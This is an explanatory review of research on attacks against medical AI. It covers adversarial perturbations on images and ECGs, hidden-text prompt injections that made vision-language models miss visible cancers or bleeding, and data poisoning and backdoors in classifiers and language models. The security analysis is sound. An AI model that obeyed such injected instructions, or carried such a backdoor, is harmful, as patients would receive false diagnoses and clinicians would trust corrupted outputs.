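Keeping the training data secret gave less protection than one might expect. Bortsova and colleagues trained target models on a tenth of one half of the data, to imitate a developer with a small private collection, and trained surrogates on the other half. The randomly initialised targets hardly changed under attack. For the retinal model this is poor evidence of safety, because its AUC was only 0.61 before the attack and 0.60 after it, so the model had learned little that an attack could disrupt. The lymph-node model is better evidence, since it worked reasonably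 well and its AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. However, the pre-trained retinal model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, although the attacker had no access to its medical training images.

### Why shared pre-training helps

Every classifier has a decision boundary, the set of images at which its predicted class changes. An attack pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary. Earlier experiments by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, which Bortsova and colleagues cite, found that the boundaries of different models tend to be closer to each other than to the images, so a push that crosses one model's boundary will often cross another's too.

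Pre-training could bring the models' decision boundaries closer together in two ways. Two networks of the same architecture start from identical weights and may never move far apart. They may also keep some of the same visual features from ImageNet. Identical starting weights cannot fully explain the effect, because pre-training also helped attacks transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which have different weights. Bortsova and colleagues favoured the shared-features explanation because transfer rose most where pre-training had most improved the diagnosis. On the full lymph-node data, pre-training did not improve the diagnosis and attacks transferred less well. However, the correlation is based on only three tasks, and pre-training did slightly increase transfer with the smaller lymph-node dataset.

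Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, had the medical models' weights but used no medical images to design their attack. They used 100,000 everyday photographs to calculate a single faint perturbation for each model, then added it to every medical image. These perturbations changed about 80% of a pre-trained skin classifier's answers and 40% to 60% of the answers from a classifier for cross-sectional retinal scans. The attack could only work if the medical models still responded to patterns from everyday photographs. Training the models from random weights reduced the effect but did not remove it.

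The largest comparison comes from deepfake detection, not medicine. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, combining six architectures, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training images. They tested every model's adversarial examples on all the others. With other properties held equal, shared pre-training raised the success rate by 9 percentage points for one attack method and 21 for another. A shared architecture raised it by 22 and 13 points respectively, so which of the two matters more depends on the attack.

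### Does this make medical systems hard to attack?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical models are easier to attack than photograph models because tiny perturbations were enough to fool them. Bortsova and colleagues replied that this holds for attackers who have the model's weights. Without the weights, the perturbations became visible before the attack worked very well. Bortsova and colleagues also noted that the same perturbation size (ε) is more visible on some kinds of image than on others, so a model that can be fooled with a smaller ε is not necessarily easier to attack.

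Their measurements support the first point for models that began with random weights. At half their usual limit, or about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels, transferred PGD lowered the retinal AUC only from 0.86 to 0.72. Ma and colleagues, who had access to their own retinal model's weights, needed just 1 level to reduce its accuracy to zero. The gap fits the earlier guess that many of the smallest perturbations are bugs of a single model, though the two teams used different networks. But the reply doesn't fit the pre-trained retinal models, whose AUC fell to 0.00 under noise that Bortsova and colleagues called almost imperceptible. They note that pre-training was then common in medical imaging.

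### Learning from the target's answers

Bortsova's attackers could not send test images to the target. An attacker who can may not need a surrogate. If the software reports a probability, the attacker can add a faint pattern to an image, submit it, and keep the pattern only if the probability moves in the right direction. Koga and Takemoto studied attacks that use only queries and outputs to find one perturbation for many images in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021).

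Testing each pixel separately would take about fifty thousand queries for one small X-ray, so attackers test smooth patterns that change many pixels at once. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes such an attack, which reversed more than 40% of the correct answers given by models that read images and text. The attack needed the models' scores for each possible next word, which a finished product may not display.

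If the software returns only a label, an attacker can collect labels for many images and use them to train a surrogate model that imitates the target. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues did this against an online classifier, and more than 84% of the adversarial examples they made on the surrogate misled the classifier, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025).

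Even a few queries can make up for a poor surrogate. In the deepfake experiments, a surrogate picked without knowledge of the target succeeded on average only 7% or 20% of the time, depending on the attack. Mamede and colleagues then left out surrogates that shared the target's architecture or had all of its manipulated training images. For 64% of images, at least one of the many remaining surrogates produced a version that misled the target. This is an upper bound, since the attacker would have to know which version of each image to use. An attacker who can query the target can test the versions to find out.

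Queries can also reveal an attack. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of attacks on eye diagnosis, warns that a company might notice a dozen apparently identical photographs in a row, and that sending them would be expensive. A clinic that submits hundreds of real images a day could more easily hide a few tests among them.

### Public foundation models

Since Bortsova's experiments, developers have gained a new kind of shared starting point, the foundation model. This is a large network trained once on a huge collection of images that others reuse for many tasks. In pathology, a developer can download one and train only a small classifier on the features it produces from tissue images.

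Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked the features produced by the foundation model UNI2-h without using the small classifier built on it. They calculated a single noise pattern that made the features of an altered image as different as possible from those of the original. This took 900 image tiles and about 13 minutes on one graphics card. With this noise added, the classifier assigned only 12% of new tiles to the correct one of nine tissue types, about what random guessing would achieve.

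A company that keeps its classifier secret but builds it on a public foundation model has therefore already revealed most of what an attacker needs. Using a different foundation model from the attacker's helps, but not reliably. The pattern made on UNI2-h also reduced accuracy from 97% to 26% with Virchow2 and from 96% to 49% with Prov-GigaPath. When Wang and colleagues calculated the pattern on several models at once, it transferred more evenly to the other models.

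Wang and colleagues allowed a change of 20 brightness levels out of 255, about eight times Bortsova's limit, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Random noise of that size had almost no effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the attack's success. They also tested only small tiles, while a diagnosis usually depends on a whole slide with thousands of them. They expect the damage to carry over to whole slides but haven't shown that it does.

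### From the image file to the camera

Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the altered image goes straight into the network. In practice, the software resizes the image first, and someone may already have compressed it. Either change can erase a faint perturbation. An attacker can prepare for this by randomly resizing, shifting or distorting the image before computing the gradient at each step, so that the finished perturbation works on many versions of the image.

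The same technique improves transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) explains that attacks with many steps tend to fit the surrogate too closely, and that random resizing prevents this. Overfitting to the surrogate may be why the one-step FGSM transferred better than PGD between Bortsova's randomly initialised retinal models. Among the deepfake detectors, the attack with built-in rotations, shifts and noise also transferred better.

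Printing and photographing an image is a harsher test. Kurakin and colleagues found that many printed adversarial images still worked, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the camera faced the print directly and that light, distance and angle varied little. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed up this experiment, printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the classifier answered correctly. Perturbations calculated to allow for the printer and camera survived and often reduced accuracy to zero. They worked poorly on the files before printing because they had been calculated only for the photographed version.

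An X-ray normally reaches the software as a file, but a skin-cancer app uses a camera, which gives an attacker a way to alter the image. In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) designed faint patterns using their own classifiers, which they had trained on public skin images, and put the patterns on transparent stickers. They attached the stickers to the cameras of phones running three medical apps whose models they could not inspect. The attacks worked best on images of melanoma, with success rates of 50–80%. This showed that a patch on a lens, which Finlayson and colleagues had only imagined, can work on software already in public use.

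### Has anyone tested a marketed device?

An app can be in public use without being a certified medical device. In a review reported by Dermatology Times in 2026, only 2% of 420 dermatology apps stated that they carried a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements. Nobody appears to have published a test of a black-box attack on a diagnostic AI device that a regulator has authorised. Wang and colleagues write that even regulated systems can be compromised without access to the model, but their evidence comes from public research models. *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging* (Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2025) shows that three black-box methods degrade skin classifiers, but it also relies on research datasets.

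Manufacturers have had little interest in such tests. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* reports that its research team, which had used several commercial eye models in earlier studies, repeatedly offered to test them with attacks, but no company agreed. The team could have sent altered images through the ordinary interface but believed it would not be free to publish the results.

Three employees of IDx, a company that develops software for diagnosing retinal disease, contributed to an early study, *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues, 2018). The study compared networks that diagnose directly from a photograph with systems that first detect individual lesions and then combine the findings. The direct networks were significantly more susceptible to adversarial images. This suggests that a product's overall design can matter as much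 as the network inside it, and results from a single research classifier may not carry over to a device with several detectors.

### Conditions for success

The entries rest on research models except where the table mentions apps.

| Condition | Effect on the attacker's chances | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has the target's weights | Raises them to near certainty for undefended models | Finlayson and colleagues |
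| Target and surrogate share pre-training | Raises them greatly for retinal images and less for X-rays; mixed for lymph nodes | Bortsova and colleagues |
| Target and surrogate share an architecture | Raises them | Bortsova and colleagues; Mamede and colleagues |
| Target uses a public foundation model | Raises them, even if the final classifier is secret | Wang and colleagues |
| Attacker can try many surrogates on the target | Raises them, perhaps from under 20% to over 60% | Mamede and colleagues, on deepfake detectors |
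| Larger perturbation | Usually raises them, but makes the change easier to see | Bortsova and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Surrogate learned from other patients | Usually lowers them, but a pre-trained retinal model still failed | Bortsova and colleagues |
| Target trained from random weights on little private data | Lowers them to almost nothing, sometimes because the model is poor | Bortsova and colleagues |
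| Image passes through a printer or camera | Lowers them, unless the attacker has planned for it | *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*; Oda and Takemoto, on apps |
| Company charges for queries and watches for repeats | Probably lowers them | *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, an argument without a test |

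## Are heart tracings, tissue slides, records and chatbots misled in the same way?

Most of the attacks described so far altered single images with tens of thousands of pixels. A heart tracing is a single line, a patient record may hold only fifty answers, and a chatbot takes text as well as images as input. An attacker can use the gradient to attack all of these, but the changes that would go unnoticed differ greatly between them.

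### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time, and doctors read it by the shape and spacing of its waves. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying short ECG recordings. The network classified each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm, or too noisy to read.

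Ordinary PGD left square waves in the tracings, which no heart produces. These are likely because PGD's sign step pushes many points to the limit in one direction or the other, so two neighbouring points can end up 2ε apart. This looks like faint speckle in an X-ray, but like a row of small vertical steps in the thin line of a tracing.

Smoothing the finished perturbation would remove the steps but could also ruin the attack. Suppose the changes alternate between +10 and −10 from one point to the next. Replacing each change with the average of itself and its two neighbours shrinks it to a third of its size and reverses its sign. A slower wave, such as four points at +10 followed by four at −10, keeps most of its size.

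Han and colleagues therefore put the smoothing inside the attack:

x̂ = x + (1/5) · (u∗K₁ + u∗K₂ + … + u∗K₅).

Here x is the original tracing and u is the raw perturbation. The operation ∗ replaces each point of u with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and K₁ to K₅ are five bell-shaped sets of weights, between 5 and 19 points wide. PGD adjusts u rather than the tracing, using a gradient computed through the averaging. Rapid changes that cancel out in the averaging barely raise the loss, so PGD tends to produce slow waves.

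After the attack, the network gave a different diagnosis for 74% of the test tracings it had originally classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered tracings with their originals and judged, on average, that 1.4% belonged to a different class. They picked out the altered tracing 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with the smooth attack. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the claim that cardiologists cannot distinguish altered tracings from originals is slightly too strong. But a doctor in a clinic would have no original for comparison.

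Han and colleagues also added random noise to the altered tracings and smoothed the result, and they could still produce misclassified tracings for 87.6% of the examples. Crawford and colleagues had found that small random changes usually undo perturbations that exploit a quirk of one model, so the ECG perturbations may alter features that other models would also learn. Testing them on a second network would be a better check.

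*Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the researchers thought a hacker would struggle to repeat the attack on a real device, because it needs direct access.

According to Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, smooth perturbations remain a problem for newer ECG models. Other researchers have tried to make the altered tracings more realistic. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes a method that converts the tracing into a more abstract set of numbers, alters those numbers, and rebuilds the tracing with a network trained to produce plausible ones. Pal and colleagues used a similar approach on X-rays.

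*SCAR* (2025) goes further by forging realistic wave shapes, on the grounds that cardiologists would dismiss fine noise as jitter. This is a fair criticism of ordinary PGD, but a forged wave can change what the tracing shows medically. If the wave looks like the sign of an old heart attack, a model that reports an old heart attack has read the altered tracing correctly, and the attack is closer to a forged scan than to an adversarial example.

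### Tissue slides

A digital tissue slide is so large that software usually cuts it into tiles and analyses them separately. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues tested whether a network's design affects its vulnerability. A convolutional network, such as ResNet, slides small filters across the image and builds its answer from local edges and textures. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, converts each into a list of numbers, and combines information from all the patches, however far apart they are.

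They trained both designs on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, then tested them on 249 other patients. The table gives AUCs under white-box PGD.

| Limit (ε) | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

A convolutional network with more weights and more pre-training than the transformer was also far more vulnerable, so neither size nor pre-training is likely to explain the difference. The transformer had smaller gradients, so a change of a given size raised its loss less. It also separated the cancer types more clearly. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that hospitals should prefer transformers for pathology because transformers offer "inherent protection".

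Their results at a larger limit undermine this advice. On 450 tiles, PGD at ε = 0.0015 succeeded against ResNet 50% of the time and against the transformer 14%. At ε = 0.1, the figures were 64% and 61%. They gave the results at 0.1 little weight because a change of that size is "at the threshold for human perception". But in their blinded test, observers began to notice the noise at 0.19 for ResNet and 0.13 for the transformer, so an attacker could use 0.1 and stay below both thresholds.

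The smaller limits are too small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is less than half of one brightness level, so rounding would erase it in an ordinary image file. Most practical attacks would fall between 0.0015 and 0.1, a range for which the study has no results.

Most pathology foundation models are now transformers, but the attack on UNI2-h, with a limit of about 0.08, showed that this doesn't make them safe. In the journal version of that study, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also added the pattern they had calculated on a transformer to images given to two convolutional networks. On one collection of images, the first network's accuracy fell from 93% to 47% and the second's from 83% to 20%.

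They also measured what an attacker gains by knowing which tiles the model will analyse. Perturbations calculated for individual tiles reduced accuracy on those tiles from 97% to zero, but left it at 95% on new ones. The universal pattern did about equal damage to both sets of tiles. It worked less well on smooth muscle, possibly because that tissue has such an even texture.

The earlier version left open whether the damage would carry over from tiles to whole slides. Wang and colleagues have since tested SlideChat, a chatbot that answers questions about whole slides. They used the part of SlideChat that processes images to calculate a pattern, then added it to every tile. Accuracy in determining oestrogen receptor status, which helps decide whether a patient with breast cancer should have hormone treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Accuracy across all tasks fell less, from 54.2% to 49.1%.

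Wang and colleagues write that the disruptions "accumulate" across the slide. An average fall of five points doesn't support that, especially as the attackers had the weights of the image-processing part. The attack did affect the final diagnosis, but much less than it affected single tiles. One reason may be that accuracy can't fall as far when it starts at 54%.

### Records and questionnaires

A single pixel carries almost no information about a patient, so its value can change slightly without affecting the diagnosis. An entry in a medical record, however, is a fact about the patient, and careless changes can list a man as pregnant or introduce a billing code that does not exist. A simple program would reject either error, so an attacker has to keep the whole record medically possible.

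*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* tested such attacks on software that predicts whether a person will die within four years. The software learned which questions to ask by trial and reward, using answers from a US health survey. It asks at most eight questions from a pool of fifty items, choosing each based on the previous answers. A false answer can therefore distort the evidence for its prediction and also change what it asks next.

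The attacker had the model's weights and used six methods to alter the records, including FGSM and PGD. A program then checked the altered records against 247 medical rules. Some rules limit a single value, and others link several, such as requiring a pregnant person to be female and aged 15 to 50. If a value broke a rule, the program changed it to one the rules allowed.

Average success rates ranged from 33% for FGSM to 65% for AutoAttack, which combines several methods. But these averages cover seven limits on how much an attack could change each answer, from 0.1 to 2.0. Answers are scaled from −1 to 1, so a limit of 2.0 lets an attack change any answer to any other. The smallest limit, which lets a person's age change by about three years, is a better test of a subtle attack. At that limit, the success rates were about 18% for FGSM and 37% for AutoAttack.

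The study also reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible records. This is the share of combinations of method and limit that passed a first check (41 of 42), not a share of patients. The rules are also less strict than one would expect from their number, because the fifty items don't include blood pressure or blood glucose, which several of the published examples concern.

Even a record that obeys every rule may describe a different patient. In one example, the attack changed a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 (obese) to 18 (underweight). The program flagged this as implausible and changed the value to 22.5. The result is medically possible, but the patient is no longer obese, so it is reasonable for a model's prediction to change. Apart from changes within normal measurement error, such as a slightly different weight, altering a record usually means altering its medical content,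 so much of what the study counts as a successful attack is closer to forgery.

The study's comparison with Finlayson and colleagues does not support its conclusion that models for such records are more vulnerable than models for medical images. It attributes success rates of only 15% to 25% to their attacks, but their white-box PGD attacks always succeeded.

### Chatbots that read medical images

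A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It typically has an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector that converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model, which writes the answer. An attacker can disrupt the answer by targeting only the encoder. The encoders of commercial models are secret, so attackers use public ones as stand-ins, usually versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

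Attacks designed on one image encoder often transfer poorly to others because different encoders rely on different parts of a picture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by having a chatbot write a caption and using CLIP to find the regions that best matched the caption's words. They concentrated the perturbation in those regions, with an average limit of 8 of 255 brightness levels, and used projected gradient descent (PGD) to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original image. They sent no test queries to the target.

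In a case study, Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays, divided evenly between normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity (an abnormal pale area). GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, misdiagnosed 61% of them. However, the researchers counted every misdiagnosis as a success for the attack and did not report the model's accuracy on the unaltered images. GPT-4.1 may have misread some of the X-rays even without the alterations.

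A single qualitative case illustrates the result. GPT-4.1 diagnosed the original X-ray as lung opacity with high confidence. After the attack, it diagnosed COVID-19, also with high confidence, and described hazy patches near the edges of the lungs to support this. The case shows how convincing a wrong explanation can sound, but the diagnosis changed less than it appears to, because the model's instructions defined lung opacity as any abnormal opacity, which would include the hazy patches typical of COVID-19.

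*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and leaves the diseased area unchanged. Its program outlines the medically important region, selects ten square patches in the background, and changes pixels only in those patches, by up to 16 of 255 levels. The changes move the encoder's output for the image towards its output for a target containing a written false diagnosis. The program also rewards changes that shift the surrogate's attention (the weight it gives each part of the image) from the diseased area to the background.

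They tested six models on 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans and skin photographs. An AI judge scored how far each answer had moved towards a plausible wrong diagnosis, and a combined score from 0 to 1 also took into account how similar the altered image was to the original. The attack's combined score was 0.67 on InternVL and 0.63 on Qwen2.5-VL, two general models with public weights. It was 0.57 on BioMedLlama-Vision and 0.34 on MedVLM-R1, two specialised medical models, and about 0.41 on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

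The score of 0.41 for GPT-5 is not the share of images it misdiagnosed. The main results also include no scores for unaltered images, so the attack's effect is hard to separate from the models' ordinary mistakes. A smaller test on 100 chest X-rays did count wrong classifications, and the attack succeeded against BioMedLlama-Vision more than 90% of the time.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models that reason step by step are naturally more resistant, because MedVLM-R1 and Gemini had low scores. But the models also differ in size, training and image encoder, any of which could explain the gap. The attack depends on a program that can correctly outline the diseased area, and it may work poorly on tissue slides, which have little background to alter.

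The newest model in either study is GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues combined their method with three surrogate models and random changes to the input, and changed GPT-5.4's descriptions of everyday photographs in 82% of cases, as judged by another AI model. They did not try this on medical images, so the result suggests that newer models are still vulnerable but does not measure the error rate for diagnosis.

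### Hidden instructions

Because a chatbot takes text as input, an attacker can also mislead it with words. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model will process, such as a scan, a document or an earlier image in the same conversation. The instruction might be to describe a diseased organ as healthy.

A hidden instruction is written in ordinary language, so anyone who found it would understand it, whereas a perturbation means nothing to a human reader. The attacker needs only a way to add text to the input, not weights, gradients or a surrogate. The attack exploits a different weakness from a perturbation, which is that the model fails to separate the material it should analyse from the instructions it should follow. Like an adversarial example, and unlike poisoning, the attack leaves the model unchanged.

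In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this with images from 18 patients, including scans, skin photographs, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. All the patients had confirmed cancers that were plainly visible in the images. The researchers ran 594 attacks on four models from 2024 and measured how often each model missed the cancer.

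| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Making the text hard for a person to see weakened the attack on some models. Faint or tiny writing worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but with faint writing Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of cancers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33%. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically, which reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not work for the other three.

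In a follow-up, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. False text shown throughout a clip reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text shown only briefly reduced accuracy less. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, and its output occasionally included a warning that the text didn't match the video.

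The attack worked in both directions. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL was right 70% of the time, but only 3% when the screen displayed a false statement that there was bleeding. Some attacks also worked when the text looked like the information a surgical camera normally displays. The study used few clips, and all four models had successors by the time it appeared in July 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

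Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding. The models made more mistakes in these steps too when under attack. The researchers concluded that the false text disrupts how a model processes the video, not just its final answer. The written steps are weak evidence for this, because a model whose answer already follows the false text could generate observations to match. Asking for the steps raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

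## How can a few altered training examples corrupt a diagnostic model?

Data poisoning affects a model's weights, so every copy of the trained model has the same fault, whereas a hidden instruction misleads a chatbot only while it is part of the input.

### Three aims

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy. Pi, Wang and Pi (2025) call this untargeted poisoning in *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model*. The simplest method is to swap labels, for example by labelling many X-rays that show a pneumothorax as healthy. A test on correctly labelled images would reveal the damage, so the hospital would probably never use the model.

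An attacker who wants a single error, such as a missed melanoma in one particular photograph, has a better chance of going unnoticed. In a method called feature collision, this attacker would take photographs of benign moles and alter each one slightly, until a trained network converts it into almost the same internal numbers, or features, as the chosen melanoma. The altered photograph is the x that minimises

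‖f(x) − f(xₜ)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

Here f(x) stands for the features of an image x, xₜ is the melanoma image and x_b is the original benign photograph. The constant β sets how strongly the attacker favours a small change. The altered photograph's label, "benign", is still correct, so a doctor checking the training data would find nothing wrong. But a model trained on such photographs tends to treat images with similar features, including the melanoma, as benign.

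*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on small everyday photographs. The method succeeded 92% of the time in a set-up close to the original one, but only 7% of the time when the target photograph was mirrored. The attacker therefore needs almost exactly the image that the model will later classify, and can't get a patient's X-ray before it is taken.

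A backdoor avoids that difficulty because its trigger, the mark planted in the training data, works on any patient's image that someone can add it to.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Pi and colleagues write untargeted poisoning as two nested problems:

choose A to maximise L(D_val; θ\*), where θ\* = the θ that minimises L(A(D_train); θ).

D_train is the training data, A is the attacker's alteration of it, and D_val is a separate set of correct examples. In the first part, the attacker looks for the alteration that makes the trained model perform as badly as possible on D_val. In the second part, the developer trains the model as usual, finding the weights θ\* with the lowest loss on the altered data. To cause a single chosen error, the attacker would instead minimise the loss for the wrong label on one image.

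Solving this problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to predict how changing one training image will affect the weights of a model that hasn't been trained yet, and checking the prediction means training a whole model. Making an adversarial example is easier because the attacker can calculate from the finished model how each pixel affects the loss. Feature collision is a shortcut for poisoning that uses the features of an already trained network.

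If the attacker can also change labels, planting a backdoor hardly requires any optimisation. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) splits the training loss into two parts:

total loss = Σ L(θ; x, y) over the clean images + Σ L(θ; x′, t) over the poisoned ones.

Here x′ is an image with the trigger and t is the diagnosis the attacker wants. The first sum rewards correct diagnoses on clean images, and the second rewards the false diagnosis on images with the trigger. The attacker wants both results, and the developer's normal training process works toward them.

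### Why ordinary validation misses a backdoor

Evaluating a backdoored model requires one test that measures accuracy on clean images and another that adds the trigger to images without the target disease. The second test counts how often the model reports the disease anyway. A hospital can run only the first test because it doesn't know the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described networks that perform very well on the user's validation images but perform badly on inputs the attacker has chosen.

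Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, planted such a backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier. They used the same type of 121-layer network as CheXNet and the same public collection of 112,120 images. The trigger was a small black square:

x′ = x · (1 − m) + r · m.

The mask m is 1 where the square goes and 0 elsewhere, and r holds the black pixels. They added the square to 40% of the training images and labelled each of these with one target disease and no others.

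The table gives each measure's highest value during training. Trigger success is the share of marked images without the target disease for which the model gave that disease a probability of at least 0.9.

| Trigger | AUC on clean images | Trigger success | AUC on marked images, judged by the true diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.846 | 27% | 0.848 |
| 1 pixel | 0.824 | 100% | 0.824 |
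| 3 × 3 pixels | 0.851 | 99.8% | 0.704 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 0.850 | 99.7% | 0.727 |

The AUC on clean images hardly differs between the rows, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have no reason to suspect the poisoned models. The trigger still worked more than 96% of the time, at a lower threshold of 0.6, when Nwadike and colleagues put it at a random position in each image.

Reporting the highest values makes the attack look more effective than it was. Even the control reached 27%, so the clean model was apparently overdiagnosing the target disease at some stage of training. The single-pixel result is also weaker than it looks. In the last column, a higher figure means a less effective attack, and 0.824 equals the AUC on clean images, which suggests that at some stage the single pixel did not affect the ranking at all. The larger squares worked more consistently.

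Monitoring the model in use might not reveal the backdoor if an attacker rarely used the trigger, because the overall performance figures would barely change. Nwadike and colleagues tested the model on a mix of clean images and images with the trigger. The AUC was 0.852 when one image in a thousand had the trigger, 0.761 when one in ten did and 0.662 when half did.

Simpler models also combine high trigger success with little change in accuracy on clean images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports trigger success of 97% to 100% on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for the clothing.

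The 40% in the chest X-ray experiment amounts to tens of thousands of X-rays, far more than one dishonest employee could slip in unnoticed, so the experiment does not show that a few images are enough to corrupt a model.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 41 security studies that a much smaller number of poisoned samples, 100 to 500, can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. It also concludes that success depends only on the number of poisoned samples, so a larger training set gives no protection.

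Abtahi and colleagues apply these figures to eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals. In one, an insider with access to the image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned X-rays to a training set of a million, and the trained model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. They rate their confidence as medium for five of the attacks and low for three.

They cite three sources for the claim about numbers: a later version of *BadNets*, a study of language models, and the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. *BadNets* is mainly about developers who pay someone else to train a model, and its experiments used handwritten digits and street signs, so it is at best indirect evidence about hospital archives.

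The benchmark supports the claim that the share of poisoned images is a poor way to compare attacks, but it doesn't show that the number is a good one. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so a set ten times larger contained ten times as many poisoned images. If the number alone decided the outcome, attacks should have succeeded more often on larger sets, but they found no consistent trend.

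The language-model study is much stronger evidence. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

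Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a narrower task. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. One backdoor made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%.

But the number needed depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model secretly use a software tool. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it contradicts the range of 100 to 500.

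### What holds for image classifiers

The evidence for images is more mixed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned photographs to some 600,000 used to train a face recognition system. The system then identified more than 90% of images with the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen. Poisoning less than 0.01% of the training data can therefore be enough, at least when the attacker controls the labels.

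Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested more directly whether a backdoor's strength depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set. They trained CLIP models on captioned images from the web. Each poisoned image had a small checkerboard patch and a caption describing the wrong object. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong in sets of up to a million examples but was weaker in larger ones. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found a compatible pattern, in which the attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples and then levelled off.

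Carlini and Terzis measured a backdoor's strength by how similar the model's features were for different images with the patch. A backdoor that is strong by this measure may not cause a wrong answer every time. When they counted misclassifications, 300 poisoned examples among 3 million gave a success rate of about 50%.

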